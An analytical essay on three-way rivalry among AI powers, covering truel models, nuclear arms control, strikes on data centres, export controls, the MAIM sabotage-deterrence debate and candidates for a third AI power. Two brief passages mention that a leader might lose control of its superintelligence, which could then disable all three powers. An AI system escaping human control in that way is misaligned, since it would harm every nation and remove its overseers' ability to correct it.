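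The choice also depends on what counts as a great power. Motin excludes eight three-power systems that other scholars have identified in the ancient Near East, India, and medieval Europe and the Mediterranean, because those scholars use different definitions. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) describes three analyses that classed the world of 1919 differently, one as dominated by a single power, one as evenly multipolar and one as unevenly multipolar.

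Motin's figures also conflict with an assumption that Wagner and Schweller share, because the strongest power in both Chinese systems initially had more troops than the other two combined. Wei had about 500,000 soldiers, while Wu had 230,000 and Shu 102,000 shortly before each fell. Eastern Wei had close to 200,000, compared with nearly 100,000 for Liang and about 50,000 for Western Wei. The weaker states still lasted for decades, helped by mountains, the Yangzi River and Wei's need to guard long borders in every direction.

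Only the Eastern Mediterranean comes close to the balance the theories describe. Egypt could mobilise 70,000 to 75,000 troops, the Seleucids 60,000 to 70,000 and Macedon about 40,000. The three powers fought four central wars, but none of the three destroyed another in almost eighty years, and Egypt was in mortal danger only after it had collapsed internally. The wars count against the idea that three powers are peaceful, but the outcome fits Wagner's claim that they tend to survive. Motin set out to measure war rather than survival, so the high count of wars does not refute the main part of Wagner's theory.

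### Three nuclear powers

None of these ancient states could destroy an enemy that had already defeated it. The United States and Russia could do so with nuclear weapons, and China is expanding its nuclear forces. Motin expects three-way rivalry to encourage larger arsenals, because a state might fear that a nuclear exchange with one rival would leave it too few weapons to deter the other.

Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that China's build-up would make nuclear parity unattainable. Two rivals can have equal arsenals, but three cannot each match the other two combined unless none of them has any warheads. If each has 1,550 warheads and A builds up to 3,100 to match B and C combined, B will need 4,650 to match A and C, and C will then need 7,750 to match A and B.

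The usual reply is that deterrence does not require parity. A state needs only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage after it is attacked. If it can always keep 200 warheads hidden at sea, for example, it makes little difference whether its enemies have 1,500 or 15,000. Waltz attributed the relative peace of the Cold War partly to both superpowers' ability to strike back.

This reply is convincing as long as the weapons can survive. Numbers matter more if two rivals could pool their forces to find and destroy those weapons, or if a state wants to do more than retaliate. American planners have long aimed to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and China's new missile silos give them more targets. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States had to plan for simultaneous conflicts with Russia and China. Krepinevich's argument is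 therefore stronger as a forecast of an arms race than as proof that deterrence will fail.

New START, the treaty that limited two of the three arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, ending its legal limits and provisions for inspections. It had allowed the United States and Russia to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads each. Russia had suspended its participation in early 2023. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but a voluntary promise would not restore inspections.

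A three-way replacement would be harder to negotiate. Equal limits would let any two countries outnumber the third by two to one. Limits based on current arsenals would keep China permanently behind, and China has refused to join three-way talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than the others'.

Secure retaliation by all three powers changes every model in which one power eliminates another. Suppose that in a truel, a player who is hit always has time for one last shot, which never misses. If A kills B, B kills A, and C is the sole survivor. Everyone would rather be C, so nobody fires. The weakest player is safe even if the other two are friends, because it can retaliate.

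The same applies to coalitions. In the example of the prize worth 100, two states would always attack the third unless they would lose more than a third of the prize's value in winning, and their losses from nuclear retaliation would be far greater. Schweller's isolated pole no longer needs an ally to survive, and a threatened state no longer has to win over one of its enemies with concessions.

Wagner's reason for rescuing others also becomes weaker. If C can deter A by itself, it has less need to stop A from conquering B. A country without secure weapons of its own may therefore be less safe when its neighbours have them.

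Nuclear weapons protect a state only against attacks that its enemies believe it would answer with nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities in response to an invasion is credible, but the same threat is much harder to believe if a rival has only damaged some factories or computer systems, even if the victim loses its lead in an important technology as a result.

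## What counts as a disabling shot between AI powers

AI powers might attack one another's technology even if they would never attack one another's cities, because few would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for damaged computers. The truel describes their contest only if at least one such attack works as a *disabling shot*, an attack that removes a rival from the contest for the period that matters.

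How long a setback must last to disable a country depends on where AI is heading. If progress continues at a steady pace, a country that loses a year is a year behind but can still compete. If one country is about to gain a permanent lead, a delay of a few months could leave its rivals unable to ever catch up.

### Five properties of a shot

In a truel, a hit is permanent, everyone sees who fired, and firing costs nothing in itself. Shots between AI powers differ in at least five ways:

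- The chance of success corresponds to marksmanship, but it depends on the target's defences as well as the shooter's skill.
- The time out is how long the target loses its ability to compete, which may be much shorter than the time it needs to rebuild a damaged site.
- A shot that the shooter can repeat may matter even if each hit is minor. If one attempt a year succeeds half the time and each success costs the target six months, the target advances at three quarters of its normal speed.
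- The target may or may not know who fired. With one rival it has an obvious suspect. With two, it may retaliate against the wrong one.
- The shooter may pay for the shot in lost trade, retaliation or war.

The ratings below are rough inferences for shots at a country with many data centres and developers.

| Candidate | Chance of success | Time out | Repeatable | Shooter known | Cost to the shooter |
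|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes on data centres | High against one site, low against a whole country | Months or years for a site | Yes | Usually | War |
| Covert sabotage of AI development | Uncertain | Short, if developers have good backups | Until the target fixes the weakness | Often not | Low unless discovered |
| Chip export controls | Good for slowing a rival, poor for stopping it | Until the rival finds other chips | Yes, by tightening the rules | Yes | Lost sales and retaliation |
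| Rare-earth controls | Uncertain | Until buyers find other suppliers | Yes, but less effective each time | Yes | Lost sales and retaliation |
| Withdrawing access to AI models | Low against a country with its own models, high against one without | Until users find a substitute | Yes, but less effective each time | Yes | Lost sales and trust |
| A decisive lead in AI | Unknown | Possibly permanent | No need | Yes | A costly race, and the risk of attack or of losing control of the AI |

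### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon's cloud customers in the Gulf began to report outages on 1 March 2026, after Iranian missiles and drones struck targets in and around Dubai. Amazon first said that "objects" had hit a data centre and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that by 3 March Amazon had confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a near miss had damaged a third site, in Bahrain.

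Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, and an Iranian news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody outside the American government seems to know whether the strikes affected any military computing.

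The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* counts about 60 disrupted services, and the outages affected civilian users of banks, payment systems and delivery apps. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones that can stand in for one another. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans could not cope with losing both at once.

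Iran also showed it could repeat the shot. It struck Bahrain again a few weeks after the first strike there and once more in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted at the end of April and that Amazon expected repairs there to take several months. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July.

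On 15 September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026), the Bahrain region shut down completely in April. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the region will probably be offline for at least nine months.

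The strikes therefore did lasting damage to the sites, but they did not disable an AI power. Iran had damaged a few sites belonging to one company, thousands of miles from the main American data centres. Most customers had moved to other regions before Amazon declared the data lost. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, most of it for new infrastructure. American firms still led the AI frontier in December.

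Iran was also already at war with the United States and Israel, so the strikes had less serious consequences for it than they would have had for a country at peace. Even so, the United States responded by attacking an Iranian data centre, as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

A smaller AI power might find such an attack harder to survive. The UAE had planned to put five gigawatts of AI computing on one campus of 26 square kilometres. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites officials and executives who now expect a network of sites across the country, with air defences and perhaps some sites underground. If a country keeps most of its compute in one place, a single successful attack could remove it from the contest until it rebuilds, unless it can rent capacity abroad.

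### Cutting off chips, minerals and models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using this remote access to get around the restrictions, according to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

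The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers there. The US government fears that chips sent to those countries will end up in Chinese hands.

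*The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. If Moonshot advanced at half its former speed while the American frontier kept its pace, a three-month lag would grow to nine months after one year and fifteen after two. That would seriously hurt Moonshot, but other Chinese developers might have more chips of their own.

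More than four years of export controls have not put China out of the race. By Raschka's measure, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them.

Export controls work slowly because the chips a country already owns keep running. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of compute, A doubles its stock every year, and export controls keep B from adding any. After two years, B has a quarter as much compute as A. B can use that time to make its own chips or learn to do more with fewer. Unlike a bullet wound, the controls can be undone, so A can offer to lift them in return for concessions.

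China can restrict inputs too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and chip-making equipment. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much wider rules that would also have covered some foreign products, including materials for advanced chips, that contained small amounts of Chinese material. In November it suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade truce.

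A shortage of rare earths could delay new chips, but it would not stop existing data centres. Much of the damage would fall on third countries, since Taiwan makes most advanced chips and the Netherlands and Japan supply important machines for making them.

A government can act much faster by cutting off a finished AI model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July, so a foreign organisation that relied on them needed another supplier for 19 days. An October analysis in *Lawfare* treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

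Cutting off access to American models would be a weak shot at China, which has its own. Against a country without any, it is almost certain to work, takes effect immediately and needs no weapons. But each use gives customers another reason to switch to open-weight models, which they can keep running once downloaded. The best of these are Chinese, so Washington could strengthen its main rival.

### Sabotage as deterrence

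None of these measures has removed a major AI power, but states may try to deter each other by threatening more drastic action. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this kind of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one state bids for dominance through *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid.

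The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or deterrence by nuclear retaliation. But a MAIM attack is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, not to retaliate for an earlier attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They think this standoff already exists by default, and recommend inspections and agreed limits to make it safer.

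Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduces the argument to three premises. The example has the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If China does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

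### Would China expect to be dominated?

The case for the first premise rests largely on *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The first country to achieve this might then invent weapons that could defeat even nuclear-armed rivals.

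In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader would get so far ahead. They estimate that China is only about six months behind, and they think it could steal a leading model and protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Suppose the follower is three months behind when the leader's research speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower can begin its own recursion, the leader will have made as much progress as it previously would have in 30 months. This answers the point about the small gap well, but is less convincing on theft and nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks that even an ambitious attempt to disable a nuclear arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

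China would also have to recognise the danger in advance. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow, and gives the first premise a probability of about 70%.

### Would China attack, and would it work?

A government that intends to stop a dangerous project must first recognise it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that counting a rival's chips and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms can produce unexpected advances. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden bursts and at many laboratories. A government could be dominated if it misses a breakthrough, or start a needless conflict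 if it wrongly believes one has occurred.

A third power would make false alarms more common. Suppose each power has a 10% chance a year of wrongly concluding that a given rival is bidding for dominance, and that these mistakes are independent. With two powers, there are two such judgements, and at least one false alarm occurs in 19% of years. With three powers, there are six judgements, and the figure is 47%.

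Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, an American institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, argues that this is circular, because a state needs a believable threat to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be much more aggressive.

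The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. AI systems can take over research gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line and expect superintelligence to follow months or years later. MIRI thinks it could follow too quickly for anyone to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that red lines need not be precise. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the limit by bringing down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas rivals may not notice a forbidden act inside a company's computers, which makes a vague red line harder to enforce there.

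Even if China saw a clear danger, it might be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also think attackers could hide their identity. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works without attribution, because a state may abandon a project it expects to lose, whoever might attack it. That is true of deterrence, but a victim that blames the wrong country could still start a war. A third power might even attack one rival and let it blame the other.

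The attack would also have to cause a long enough delay. MIRI argues that developers could detect interference with a training run and return to an earlier saved version, so sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In crisis tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly. These games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well sabotage works.

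Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could train its models at several sites or underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a leading data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The buried centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and rivals could attack it before it was finished. The UAE's revised plans suggest that governments will consider such protection after a bombing. But everyday AI services are much easier to spread across many sites than a single large training run.

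Delaney gives the second premise a probability of about 60%. China might see no need to attack if it thought it could catch up by copying American models. Hendrycks and colleagues count stealing a model as covert sabotage, but theft helps the thief narrow the gap without removing the victim from the contest.

### Would the United States back down?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that the threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state, because a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, and the attempt uses resources worth 10. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, the attempt is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while stopping is worth zero. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the attempt worth less than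 stopping.

The attacker could change this calculation by also threatening other assets. If the leader expected to lose a further 20, the attempt would be worth −10. MIRI warns that this would turn MAIM into a more dangerous kind of deterrence, in which the attacker goes beyond blocking the project and punishes the whole country. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even if the leader continues, because the leader must spend money on protection and its rivals learn how determined it is.

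Delaney thinks American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might offer to slow its own AI development in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing or refuse to look weak. Delaney puts the probability of the third premise at about 60% too.

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, so the result is most useful for showing that three steps can each be fairly likely even when all three together are unlikely.

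Delaney's estimates put the probability of a damaging attack at 42%, not 25%. The second premise already includes a delay of at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is the product of the first two estimates, 0.7 × 0.6. The 25% is lower because the third premise also requires the United States to back down. A six-month delay could let China overtake the United States, but it would be a disabling shot only if the contest ended before the United States recovered.

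### A lead that disables everyone

The leader might disable its rivals without attacking them. If superintelligence gave one country what Hendrycks and colleagues call a *strategic monopoly*, the others would survive as states but could no longer affect the outcome. The same lead would disable both rivals at once, so the leader would not have to choose a target.

Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that also guarantees it with almost no losses. A country with the first kind might still not attack a nuclear-armed rival, to avoid losing some of its own cities. It would also have to keep control of its superintelligence, which could otherwise disable all three powers.

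A decisive lead for the strongest power would put both of the others out of the contest, so both have reason to stop the leader in time. The weakest could not rely on its usual protection in a three-player duel, which is that the two better shots aim at each other.

But each rival would rather let the other stop the leader. Suppose either can do so but would lose 30, mainly from retaliation, and both will lose 100 if neither acts. A lone rival would certainly act. With two rivals, there is an equilibrium in which each acts with probability 70%, because waiting then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, the same as acting. The chance that neither acts is 9%. Economists call this game a *volunteer's dilemma*. It also has equilibria in which one rival always acts and the other always waits, so the two could avoid the danger by agreeing which of them would act.

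The country most willing to disable a rival might not have strong AI of its own. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage a leading project because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a country might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. In an ordinary truel, the player with the best aim is also the most dangerous opponent, but a country far behind in AI could still be among those most able to disable a rival.

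## Who could be a third AI power

Russia might be able to sabotage an American or Chinese AI project, but its own AI is far behind. South Korea develops competitive AI models, but it relies on the United States for defence. Either could count as a third power under one model of three-way rivalry but not under another, because the models have different criteria for a third player.

An actor passes the capability test if its AI is comparable to the leaders'. It passes the independence test if it can act against the wishes of both leaders and neither can switch off its AI. It passes the unity test if one authority can commit its resources and keep its promises. The table is inferred from the models' assumptions.

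| Model | Capability | Independence | Unity of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truel | Some chance of disabling a leader | Free to choose its target | Able to fire as one player |
| Triad: coalitions | Enough to change which side wins | Free to join either side | Able to promise its full strength |
| Triad: the rejoicing third | Little, if both rivals want its support | Essential | Must not split between the rivals |
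| Strategic triangle | Enough to matter to both leaders | Essential, and both leaders must recognise it | Needed for lasting commitments |
| Tripolar system | More than half the leader's | Assumed | Assumed |

Only a tripolar system requires a third power to be nearly as strong as the leaders. The truel requires the least strength, since even a player who hits one time in ten counts as a participant, although that player will probably lose.

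### Half of the leader's capability

Schweller counts a state as a pole if it has more than half the capability of the strongest state. Applying this threshold to AI requires a measure of national AI capability, but there is no agreed measure, and the existing ones give different results.

| Measure | United States | China | South Korea | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | 75% of world | 15% of world | – | 20% |
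| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of world | 10% of world | – | 14% |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | – | 38% |
| Notable models, 2025 (first count) | 50 | 30 | 5 | 60% |
| Notable models, 2025 (later count) | 59 | 35 | 8 | 59% |
| Notable models, all years | 634 | 133 | 17 | 21% |

The United States is the only pole by both the cluster figures and the newer compute estimate. The cluster figures come from Epoch AI, an American research organisation, which found that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles. The compute estimate, published in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself.

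The model counts are based on Epoch AI's list of models notable for technical advances, historical significance or citations. Segal gives the figures for 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) made the first count for 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) explains that Stanford agreed to raise South Korea's total after the country's science ministry asked it to check again. Brookings quotes the ministry's later figures for all three countries, and Asia Business Daily also reports the all-time totals. China is therefore a pole by the 2025 count but not by the 2024 or all-time counts, and South Korea is not close to being one by any of them.

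Counting models gives a modest model the same weight as the best one. Compute is a better guide to resources, but the figures depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may provide about a third of China's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures chips by the electricity they need, and gets a Chinese share of about 11%. The figure is probably higher partly because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

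Some rankings are much worse. One on the chart website Voronoi puts the United Arab Emirates (UAE) second, with the computing power of 23 million Nvidia H100 chips, against 39.6 million for the United States and 0.4 million for China. It probably includes data centres that nobody has built yet, since the American figure alone is more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. By Schweller's rule, the ranking would make the UAE a pole and leave China far short of being one.

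Test scores give another different result, by which France and China would both count as poles. On the coding test that Mistral reported, its Large 4 and China's GLM-5.3 each scored about two thirds as much as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. But halving a test score does not halve a country's power, and two models that each solve 41% of the problems may not solve 82% between them.

Under Schweller's threshold, any two poles together outweigh the third. The United States has 72% of the world's compute, so no coalition of other countries could outweigh it by that measure. By the later count of models for 2025, a third country would need at least 25 models to outweigh the United States when combined with China, and at least 30 to be a pole.

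Measuring by compute may exaggerate the American lead. China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026, despite China's much smaller stock of chips. Copying may be part of the reason. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to learn from its models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that copying explains the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Ball is right, a third power could also do well with far less compute than the leader, but it would need engineers as good as Moonshot's.

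### The candidates

These ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence that follows.

| Candidate | Capability | Independence | Unity of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A good model, little compute | Partial | Weak |
| United Kingdom | Strong research and testing, no frontier developer of its own | Weak | Strong |
| Japan | Strong in robotics, behind in general models | Weak | Strong |
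| South Korea | Good models and essential memory chips | Weak, but improving | Strong |
| Gulf states | Money and energy, mostly imported technology | Weak | Strong within each state |
| India | Talent and a large market, no leading model | Partial | Strong |
| Russia | Little frontier AI, but able to attack rivals | Strong towards the US, weaker towards China | Strong |
| Coalition of middle powers | Possibly more compute than China | Partial | Weak |
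| Makers of chips and chip equipment | No leading models, but control over future chips | Weak | Strong |
| Leading AI companies | At the frontier | Weak | Strong |

### The European Union

The European Union (EU) has the money and the market to be a third power, but it is slow to use them. On 30 July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) puts the public funding on offer at €10 billion, and the EU hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that governments had committed only about €1 billion at the launch.

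Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission extended the tender deadline to 3 December because it had received no bids. In November the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs the tender, moved the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to commit funding. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned bid from Nokia and four other companies. They would spread one gigafactory across sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, which would make it harder to disable with a single attack.

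The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. Even if all seven go ahead, the programme will total only €30 billion, or about $34 billion. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. At that rate, the five companies would spend as much as the whole programme about every 18 days.

More computing centres would not make Europe independent, because the chips inside them would still be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) adds that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", in which public money can guarantee demand. This model could help European developers rent compute, but it would not give the EU a frontier laboratory it could direct.

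Mistral is the closest Europe has to a third AI power. It increasingly depends on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold from California law, 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By July 2026, neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model that met this threshold.

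The EU's greatest weakness is disunity. Its members compete over where to put data centres and whose company should lead, and changes to its long-term budget need unanimous agreement. If each of the 27 governments had a 95% chance of supporting a measure, independently of the others, all 27 would agree only about 25% of the time, while a two-thirds majority would be almost certain. France alone would be a more unified player, with its own nuclear weapons and Mistral, but it has a much smaller market and budget than the EU.

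### The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

The United Kingdom has some of the world's best AI researchers, but the most prominent British laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. Stanford HAI credits the country with one notable model in 2025. The country also has an unusual asset in the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the leading American models, sometimes before their release. Britain may therefore learn about a dangerous capability before most other governments.

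This kind of knowledge is more useful to a mediator than to a contestant. If Kydd is right, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to believe a British warning about Chinese intentions, because Britain is an American ally. The institute also has little direct power over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

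Japan is concentrating on AI for robots and industry. Its main project, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations, and its research partners include Sony, SoftBank and Honda. Noetra plans to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Japanese factories can supply data that American developers lack, but China is a strong rival here too. It installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many industrial robots in operation as Japan.

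Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the United States could refuse to supply them or their successors. Another Japanese developer, Sakana AI, depends even more directly on the United States. According to Axios, Sakana claims that its Fugu Ultra system can match Anthropic's Mythos by using American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. This protects Sakana if one American company withdraws its model, but not if the US government restricts them all.

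South Korea has a better claim to third place in model development. The Korean news service Edaily reported that in August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis called the country a "solid third", and that models from Motif and Upstage led those from outside the United States and China (Kim, 2026). Money Today (2026) credits local talent, public investment and a state programme in which Korean developers compete for support. Mistral's Large 4 has since outscored every other model from outside the two leading countries, so third place is closely contested by models well behind the frontier.

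South Korea also makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Nvidia needs such memory too. South Korea could therefore slow both leaders' production of new chips, which few countries could do.

If South Korea used that power against the United States, it would be confronting the ally that protects it from North Korea. Chanlett-Avery and Lee (2026) describe a South Korean government that is keeping the alliance steady while trying to depend on it less. President Lee Jae-myung visited China, Japan and India, among other countries, in 2026. South Korea is becoming more independent, but neither the United States nor China has much reason to think it could change sides.

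### The Gulf states, India and Russia

The Gulf states can pay for data centres and power them cheaply. The UAE also has its own family of models, Falcon, which it developed mainly for Arabic and regional uses. But the UAE's planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi depends on American chips and on partners such as OpenAI, so the US government can influence what the campus receives and who uses it. The campus may add more to American capability than to the UAE's.

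Iran's strikes have also made the Gulf a riskier place to build. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the worldwide expansion. Each Gulf monarchy can decide quickly, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for the same investment and do not act as one power.

India has a stronger tradition of independence. It has nuclear weapons, avoids formal alliances and buys arms from Russia, France and the United States. It also has a large market and many software engineers. But it has no model close to the frontier, and the IndiaAI Mission, its main public programme, began in 2024 with a five-year budget of only about $1.2 billion. If Washington and Beijing compete for India's support, they will probably do so for its market and its position in Asia rather than for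 its AI.

Russia is one of Motin's three military poles, and its government can decide without waiting for partners. Companies such as Sberbank and Yandex develop Russian-language models, but Western sanctions restrict their access to chips, and Russia increasingly depends on China for electronics. Russia's AI capability would be too weak by any reasonable measure, but its capacity for sabotage could still make it dangerous in a truel.

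### A coalition of middle powers

Since no candidate passes all three tests alone, several might try to pass them together. The United States and China have acquired about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022. The remaining 18% is more than China's share but only a quarter of the American share. A coalition could not control all of it, because American companies own data centres in many of the other countries.

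Brookings proposes a more limited arrangement between Europe, Japan and South Korea, called *modular sovereignty*. They would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, but each would control how it used the resulting models. Members would receive rights to the shared technology in return for their contributions. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single government could block them.

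Such a coalition would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Brookings proposes making up part of the difference through government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Committing 1% of that to European, Japanese and Korean AI would create €20 billion of demand a year, twice the total public funding available for the gigafactories.

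Airbus and Gaia-X are a good and a bad precedent for a joint European effort in AI. Airbus became a successful aircraft maker because one company was responsible for delivering a product and had firm orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud services, had a standards association, little capital and nobody in charge of a product. After years of work, it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

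Outside pressure could also break up the coalition. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences or use security ties to discourage members. Like the ruler in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it could punish whichever country proposes a joint project and reward the others for staying out. Japan and South Korea would be especially vulnerable because both rely on American military protection. China could weaken the coalition without threatening anyone, since its cheap open-weight models give members less reason to pay for their own.

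### Companies as third powers

A few companies control things that both leaders need. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Either could do more than most states to slow the production of AI hardware.

But neither could freely choose which side to help. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, partly because of American pressure, and American export rules also cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology. Taiwan depends on the United States for support against China, which claims the island as its territory. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain, so a collapse in supply would hurt China more.

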